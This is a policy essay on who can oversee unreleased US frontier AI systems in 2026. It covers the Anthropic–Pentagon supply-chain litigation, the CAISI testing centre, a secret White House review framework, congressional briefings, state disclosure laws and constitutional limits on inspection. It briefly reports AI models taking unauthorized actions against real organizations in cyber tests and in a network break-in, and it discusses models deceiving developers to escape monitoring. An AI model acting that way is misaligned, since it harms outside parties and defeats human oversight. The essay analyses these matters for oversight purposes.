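Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

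Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth based it on two laws. Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there and in San Francisco.

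Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access its models once the military had them, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

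Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied the procurement law. She left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere and rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The judges in Washington were more deferential. On 8 April they refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a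 fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read the 2018 procurement law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military could not keep using old versions forever. He also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it had spoken publicly about AI safety.

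Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deliberate subversion because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, openly enforcing a contract did not qualify. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings stood in late November 2026. The appeals court had accepted Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, but said it did not control the broader one. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive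 rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Litigation made the government produce its reasons, and one judge found them inadequate. It also made useful facts public. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were only contractual promises, which the company had no technical way to enforce, and it could not directly see how the department used Claude. By August the government was also discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive settings. But neither side needed to prove what Anthropic's unreleased systems could do, so the judges had no reason to find out.

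### When nobody sues

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If one of them agrees to "any lawful use" and the government then uses its model to watch political opponents, neither party will sue, because both have what they want from the contract. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law offers judicial review to a party notified of its exclusion. A supplier that the Pentagon keeps therefore has nothing to challenge under that law. A judicial review clause in an AI law would have the same weakness if only the lab could use it.

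Outsiders have trouble suing because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 by five votes to four. The plaintiffs, who were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, could not show that the government was intercepting their messages, because the targets were secret. A few months later Snowden leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue over the records, and it won the 2015 ruling in New York. People harmed by a lab's unreleased system would need a similar leak to sue.

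The phone companies could have challenged the orders in the surveillance court years earlier, but Eagan noted in 2013 that none ever had. Yahoo did contest a different kind of surveillance order in 2007 but lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day if it did not comply. An AI lab that depends on the government for contracts and permits might well cooperate too.

Congress partly solved this problem in 1978 by making the government apply to the surveillance court even when nobody opposes the application. Congress could similarly require a lab to get a judge's permission before using its most dangerous systems internally. But such a court learns only about activities that someone submits to it. President George W. Bush began the Stellar Wind programme without the court's approval, and for years his officials told only its presiding judge. Another judge, James Robertson,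 resigned from the court within days of reading about the programme in the press.

### Courts under the five tests

Federal judges are best protected against removal. They hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and the Constitution forbids cutting their pay. A judge who leaves the surveillance court returns to full-time work as a district judge, so the court's judges have little to lose by ruling against the government.

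The court's appointment process is weaker. The Chief Justice alone chooses all eleven judges and the three who hear appeals, so the number of judges provides little protection if the Chief Justice favours the executive. In July 2013 Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* that Republican presidents had appointed ten of the eleven members to the federal bench, and that half of Chief Justice John Roberts's choices since 2005 had once worked for the executive branch. Yet Bates and Walton, whom George W. Bush appointed as district judges and Roberts chose for the surveillance court, wrote two of its sternest opinions. Life tenure has probably mattered more than the method of selection so far. Letting the chief judges of different circuits each pick a member, as some senators proposed in 2013, would still be an easy precaution.

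Relying on one side for the facts has done more damage. In 2009 and 2011, the judges learned of violations from the government's own lawyers. Amici can improve the legal argument, but they cannot tell a judge about a programme or a test result that the government has left out. A court for AI labs would need its own technical inspectors, with access to the labs' logs, to check what the lawyers told it.

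The surveillance judges also have limited freedom to tell others what they learn. The attorney general must send their significant opinions to the congressional intelligence and judiciary committees, but the public saw almost none of them until 2013. A 2015 law requires the government to review significant opinions for release, though the executive still decides what to black out. Ordinary courts routinely publish their reasoning, so the public knows far more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than about any agreement between the Pentagon and a more accommodating lab.

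## Who could see unreleased American AI systems in 2026

In 2026 no federal law gave an overseer a standing right to examine an AI system that a lab had not released. Government testers examined some of these systems because the companies agreed. The American testers among them all ultimately worked for the president. Members of Congress saw what companies and officials chose to show them. Legal duties to report on internal deployment came mainly from California and the European Union.

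### The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026, the administration made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and it then renamed the centre CAISSI.

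OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre may evaluate models before and after their public release, but no law requires companies to take part. The Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

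Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but listed none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but outsiders cannot check.

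The centre has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But neither the labs nor other agencies have to act on its findings. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier. Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between officials and business leaders with influence over the president.

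The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Export controls can therefore restrict internal deployment, but the government does not learn from them what a company is doing with a model.

### New leaders and fewer reports

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

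Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask why the White House had ousted Burns and Fall. But in the same letter, he called Fall's departure a resignation (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Burns's removal is much better documented.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the pause, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes its story. CAISI still published a joint assessment with the British institute in July, on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to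 study under the administration's own AI plan.

That summer, Britain's institute publicly disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the disclosure embarrassed the testers as well as the labs. CAISI's staff would have needed permission to publish something similar.

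### The June order and the secret framework

Trump signed the new executive order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reproduces the order's text with comments by its researchers in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

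Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some companies considered too long. The order explicitly does not authorize a compulsory licence for new models.

James Sanders, one of the CNAS researchers, noted that the arrangement applies only to models a company plans to release, not to internal deployment. He thought this might encourage labs to keep more of their AI use in-house. The order would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Sanders also noted that the test covers hacking but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

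Another CNAS researcher, Daniel Remler, called it a mystery that CAISI was not at least a joint leader of the work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that CISA, which did have a leading role, had lost a third of its staff and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office.

A company might also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Other labs could see that a dispute with the administration might lead to similar measures against them.

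On 4 August the White House showed several leading AI companies the finished framework for these reviews, and they agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Reports collected by Nolan suggest that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies were to submit models almost ready to launch. During the review they would keep the model in a secure environment, log access to it and limit their own employees' use.

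The limit on employees is the only reported part of the framework that directly affects internal deployment. It would apply for a month at most, by which time staff might already have used the model for several months. The government would learn the finished model's capabilities, but not necessarily how the company had been using it.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Critics objected to the arrangement for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, thought it was becoming a licensing regime, while Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in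 public.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members come from several agencies, but Trump alone can overrule or dismiss all of them.

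About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in *The Information*, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to two of Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited the two advisers to help manage the centre.

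On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. Some critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

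The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the SI Force, had commissioned a report from his science advisers on AI risks, and would ensure American leadership in AI.

### Is CAISI captured?

There is little public evidence that the labs have captured CAISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which a company that wanted a weak overseer would be unlikely to do. The White House also removed Burns partly because he had worked for a lab.

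CAISI is much more exposed to capture by the president. Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, although several pending bills would. The White House can replace its director, and in 2026 the White House stopped most of CAISI's reports and drew its staff into an informal chain of command. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result. But if officials suppressed a finding about a company the president favoured, the public would probably not find out, because it no longer sees most findings.

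The administration has reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals and foreign spies, and the NSA knows more about such attacks than a small civilian office does. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, accepted the security concerns in his June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because outside researchers learn from it.

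These grounds justify keeping test questions and unrepaired software flaws secret. Testers usually withhold these and still publish their results and methods, as Sanders pointed out. Hiding the framework is harder to justify, since the companies it applies to have already seen it. Publishing the exact threshold for a covered model might reveal sensitive information, but the administration could redact the threshold and publish the rest.

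Rivalry among officials inside the administration may well have prevented some bad decisions. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* summarizes a *Politico* report of three camps. David Sacks, then an influential adviser, wanted few restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter ones, and Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured voluntary early access. This rivalry would give no protection if the president himself wanted to misuse a lab's system, because each camp depends on his support.

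### Auditors by 31 December

The SI Force has also asked companies to bring in outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. In early December they agreed to the dates published in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should have:

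- formed an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hired an external auditor;
- announced a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review whether they are complying.

The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The listed commitments also don't specify whether auditors will see unreleased systems or may report problems to anyone outside the company. Each company hires its own auditor, and *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) identifies this as a weakness in existing outside assessments of AI systems. METR's review of four labs' internal models earlier in the year showed that voluntary access can still produce useful information.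 An auditor with similar access would be a real improvement, but one who reads only the company's safety documents would add little.

### What companies showed Congress

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave Congress some of its first briefings on advanced hacking models. They held separate classified sessions in April for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

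On 13 May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members of the same committee. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee were among the members absent. Democrats on the committee asked for a further briefing at a classified level.

Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos from the head of the NSA, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. They therefore had a source besides the company, but that source worked for the president.

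Members saw the demonstration eleven weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos and five weeks after the company publicly announced the model, which was still unreleased. Attendees described discussions of software flaws, competition with China, safeguards and which federal agencies could use the model. They did not mention discussing how Anthropic used Mythos in its own research, which is what an overseer of internal deployment would most need to ask about.

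A live demonstration is more informative than the oral briefings Jay Rockefeller received about Stellar Wind. But Anthropic chose the examples, and a model that finds flaws in old software may have other abilities that nobody thinks to demonstrate. Legislators would learn more if their own technical staff could use the system for a few days and choose the tasks.

### What Congress can demand

A congressional committee can subpoena a lab's documents and executives, so its access does not depend on the lab's consent. But the intelligence agencies' duty to inform Congress does not extend to companies. A lab has no continuing duty to tell Congress about a new system, and a committee is unlikely to request records of a project it does not know exists.

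Executive Order 14409 may have accidentally given the intelligence committees a better source of information about unreleased models. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so the committees have a stronger legal claim to its records than to those of a civilian testing office. If the NSA tests a model before release, the committees could ask for the results. The agency might reply that testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity, and the committees would then have to argue that it is. They would still learn nothing about models that labs never submit.

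Members of both parties wrote to the administration that summer. On 3 August, Senator Mark R. Warner and four other Democratic senators asked who decides whether a model is dangerous, what legal authority they use, how a company can appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing. They gave the administration 30 days to reply. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reproduces their nine questions. Most concerned fairness to companies and their customers, and none were directly about internal deployment.

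Two days later Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, asked about it explicitly in a letter to Bessent. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) calls the lack of rules for unreleased systems the "undisclosed models loophole", a phrase from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Banks asked how easily China could steal the models and when they might greatly speed up AI research, and he requested a briefing for his staff within 60 days. His letter is good evidence that a Republican can support oversight of unreleased systems on national-security grounds without sharing the Democrats' distrust of the White House.

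*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced the framework, which was still secret. All these letters were requests. A senator who does not chair a committee usually cannot force an agency to answer, and in 2026 Democrats chaired no committees.

On 19 November, 26 members of the House founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of them were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Representative George Whitesides announced in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) that the group would promote safety legislation. It also plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members after serious incidents. A caucus is a voluntary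 association and cannot issue subpoenas, so companies can decline to attend its briefings. It could still help members ask better-informed questions in the committees where they do have power.

The Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will then choose which subpoenas to issue and hearings to hold. They could ask for the secret framework, CAISI's unpublished reports and the labs' records of internal use. They will have a stronger political motive than the Republicans had to examine the president's dealings with AI companies. Congress may therefore learn considerably more about the labs in 2027 without any change in the law, but its access could shrink again after a later election.

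### Reports that the law requires

Some overseers outside Washington do not depend on the president or a lab's invitation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, and its voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply.

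| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab must report about internal use | Summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Much the same | Under the Code, how it uses a model, including to build, oversee or test other models |
| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
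| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

California comes closest to requiring regular reports on unreleased systems, because a lab's duty applies whether or not it sells the model. The lab must also publish a general plan for managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human control. But the Office of Emergency Services receives only a summary of the lab's own assessment, and the law does not give the office inspectors to examine the model or check the summary against the lab's logs.

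The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass incident reports to its legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized report on the incidents. If a company makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is very little for a leading lab.

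SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception substantially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the incident, even though the agents had attacked two companies' networks.

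The definition of catastrophic risk matters more to anyone worried about a faction seizing power. California's definition covers mass death or more than $1 billion of damage caused by weapons, by certain serious crimes an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or by a system that escapes its developer's control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The required assessments might therefore not cover a chief executive who secretly used a model to plan a political takeover, or a president who used one under a plausible legal theory. The European Code comes somewhat closer to covering such cases, because its list of risks includes large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

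California also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. This gives them an alternative to the urgent-concern route to the intelligence committees, which they cannot use. A researcher outside the safety teams could be the first to notice something wrong but may not qualify for this protection.

In Europe the main report is due when a company puts a model on the market. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a lower computing threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the Commission may learn of a system before customers do. It is less clear what a company must do if it never intends to sell the system. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, and it can demand documents and access to a model for its own tests. These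 powers are stronger than California's, but the Commission would have difficulty using them on a system that stays inside an American lab.

The Trump administration wants to limit the states' role. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer them to a Justice Department group that could challenge them in court. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) listed the review as overdue in April. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but a court or Congress could set one aside. If that happened to the California and New York laws, labs would have no comparable duty to tell any American government about the risks of their internal AI use.

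## How far AI labs resemble intelligence agencies

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, proposed that Congress regulate the government's riskiest AI systems much as it regulates covert action. Her proposal covers systems that military and intelligence agencies use. Extending it to private labs takes further argument, because a lab has constitutional rights that an agency lacks and does not depend on Congress for its budget.

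### The signed determination

Covert action law gets much of its force from requiring the president to sign a written finding. In it, the president must name every agency that will fund the operation or play a significant part in it, and disclose whether anyone outside the government will do so. In an emergency the president can decide first, but officials must record the decision at once and produce a written finding within 48 hours. The U.S. Code also forbids agencies to spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. Notice then goes to Congress, usually to both intelligence committees.

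Deeks would have the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk system. She had in mind systems that could start a war or launch a strike without a human decision, systems whose output leads directly to someone's detention or prosecution, and systems whose exposure could cause a diplomatic crisis. The president would describe the system, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that using it was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. If signing every determination was too much for the president, Cabinet members could sign for their own departments. Certain committees would be notified soon afterwards and would later receive reports of significant failures and changes. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks still recommended this approach, partly because people agree on procedures more easily than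 on substance.

Deeks describes national security agencies' use of AI as a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in a 2025 book with a similar title. The agencies work in secret, so outsiders cannot see how they reach decisions. AI systems are also opaque, so even the officials making a decision may not know why a system recommended it. In a review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) points out that legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, or whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

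Frontier AI labs, like intelligence agencies, are hard to oversee because they keep information secret and because outsiders struggle to understand their work. The labs' secrecy is commercial rather than classified. It is mainly a legal barrier, which Congress can reduce within constitutional limits. But no statute can make a model's workings intelligible, so overseers also need the staff, tools and time to test a system that its own developers do not fully understand.

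Deeks also counts technology companies among the outsiders who might restrain an agency, since agencies depend on their expertise. Patel doubts this, because the companies have pushed hard for military AI and could be careless or untruthful about their own systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to both views, since Anthropic refused the government's terms but other companies had not objected. Even if companies can restrain agencies, a company cannot serve as the outside check on itself.

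### Money and appointments

Congress can refuse to fund an intelligence programme, and the Senate can reject the person nominated to run the agency. Congress has neither power over a lab, whose money comes from investors and customers and whose directors choose the chief executive. This difference is set by law, and Congress could remove it only through something close to nationalization.

Attaching conditions to federal contracts is probably the best substitute. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists funding conditions among the more promising powers the government already has. Congress could require any lab that sells to the government to open its internal systems to named overseers. It could also forbid agencies to pay a lab that had not filed the required notices, much as it forbids them to pay for a covert action without a presidential finding.

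A lab can avoid such conditions by giving up government work, though few would want to. A more serious problem is that the executive branch writes and enforces federal contracts. Judge Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it during a contract dispute, and the administration could also use a condition meant to open labs to Congress to pressure them. Congress would do better to write the condition into a statute and let someone other than the department buying the AI decide whether a lab had complied.

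The survey also describes a power that does not depend on contracts. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act let the president gather information for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to require developers to report continually on their training runs, the results of safety tests, and who held a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries, and critics questioned whether a law about production could support a standing duty to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can therefore obtain this information without a new AI law, but the next president can stop asking for it. Congress would see the reports only if it required the executive to share them.

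### Inspecting a lab

The Fourth Amendment gives companies some protection against government inspectors. The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

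This is a smaller obstacle to inspecting labs than it may seem. The hotel owners had not challenged the duty to keep records. The Court added that police could demand the register with an administrative subpoena, as long as the owner could contest it. Such a subpoena is usually a simple form that an officer can issue without probable cause. For a surprise visit, police could get a warrant without telling the owner. An officer who suspected that someone would tamper with the register could guard it until the hearing. An AI law could similarly order a lab to preserve its logs while a judge considered its objection.

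The Court allows looser rules for "closely regulated" industries, but has recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads the hotel decision as narrowing this exception further. AI labs may pose as clear a risk to the public as junkyards do, but they have no comparable history of government inspection. Even if a court added them to the list, the government would have to show that warrantless inspections were necessary and that the law limited inspectors' discretion. Before the hotel decision, the Court upheld one such law, which required inspectors to visit mines at least four times a year.

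These limits are useful for distributed oversight. The Supreme Court worried that police could use inspections as "a pretext to harass" hotel owners, and a president could do the same to a lab that displeased him. A fixed inspection schedule and a judge who hears objections would make that harder, without letting the lab keep inspectors out for long.

### Trade secrets

Labs will also object that their training methods and model designs are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit before it could sell its pesticides. The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to publish some of the data and use it to evaluate competitors' products.

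Whether this counted as a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From October 1978, the law specified what the agency could do with submitted data, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law provided. Between 1972 and 1978, however, the law had guaranteed protection for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Even then, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the agency's use of the data. Congress should therefore define overseers' rights before labs hand anything over, and promise only as much secrecy as it intends to maintain.

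The *Monsanto* decision fits internal deployment imperfectly. The company received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, and the Court treated this as a voluntary exchange. A lab that uses a system only internally asks the government for nothing, so it could argue that no exchange took place.

Secure access on the lab's premises is a good reply to that argument. According to the Court, a trade secret is valuable because of the advantage it gives over competitors. That advantage stays largely intact if an inspector tests a model in the lab's building, takes no copy and may not discuss it with competitors. The inspector might still go to work for a competitor later, so the law would need to restrict such moves for a few years. Confidential reports also carry less risk, because competitors don't see them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data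 Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the provisions of California's SB 53 that keep trade secrets out of public documents a "safety valve".

### Compelled speech

A lab required to publish information can also object that the government is forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. xAI is making this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

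Sokhansanj points out that xAI's arguments in the training data case, if courts accepted them, would also call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question. Courts have generally been lenient when governments require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts. xAI wants to confine that leniency to advertising and similar commercial speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* sides with California, arguing that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about products.

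In a case about California's climate laws, the Ninth Circuit on 9 November let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report emissions from sources they do not control and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

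By analogy, a lab could probably resist a duty to publish its opinion about the chance of a catastrophe more easily than a duty to list its internal systems and their permissions. This is a problem for SB 53, which relies heavily on labs' own views of risk. The risk summaries are confidential, which may help, but the plans that labs must publish are more open to challenge. Distributed oversight is less open to this objection because it mainly requires confidential access for a limited number of people.

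### Subpoenas

Congress can also demand a lab's records itself. The main limit, which the Supreme Court (2020) restated in *Trump v. Mazars*, is that a congressional subpoena must serve a "valid legislative purpose". A committee may seek information to help it write laws, but it may not prosecute. A committee considering an AI bill should meet this standard easily.

In *Mazars*, House committees had subpoenaed Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. *SCOTUS on Congressional Subpoenas* (2020) explains that the Court required a more careful analysis because these were a president's private papers, and left Congress's broad power over other records in place. Private companies held the records, just as a lab might hold a president's personal conversations with its model. If a committee suspected that a president was privately using an unreleased system to keep power, its subpoena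 for those conversations could therefore face the stricter test. A subpoena for the lab's own test results and its staff's logs would be easier to defend.

### Deciding when a lab must give notice

A president who approves a covert action makes an identifiable decision, and the law defines which operations need that approval. Nobody in a lab makes an equivalent decision. Engineers save many versions of a model during training. Staff begin using one of them, somebody connects it to the internet, and another team removes its safeguards for an experiment. Patel raises this problem against Deeks's proposal, writing that notification laws assume "a discrete set of identifiable actions", whereas a military AI system may run in the background all day.

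The trigger poses a legal problem, because Congress has to define it, and a capacity problem, because overseers have to be able to tell when it has occurred. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but overseers can learn little from it about what a lab does with the finished model. Dangerous uses matter more, but lawyers can dispute which uses count as dangerous.

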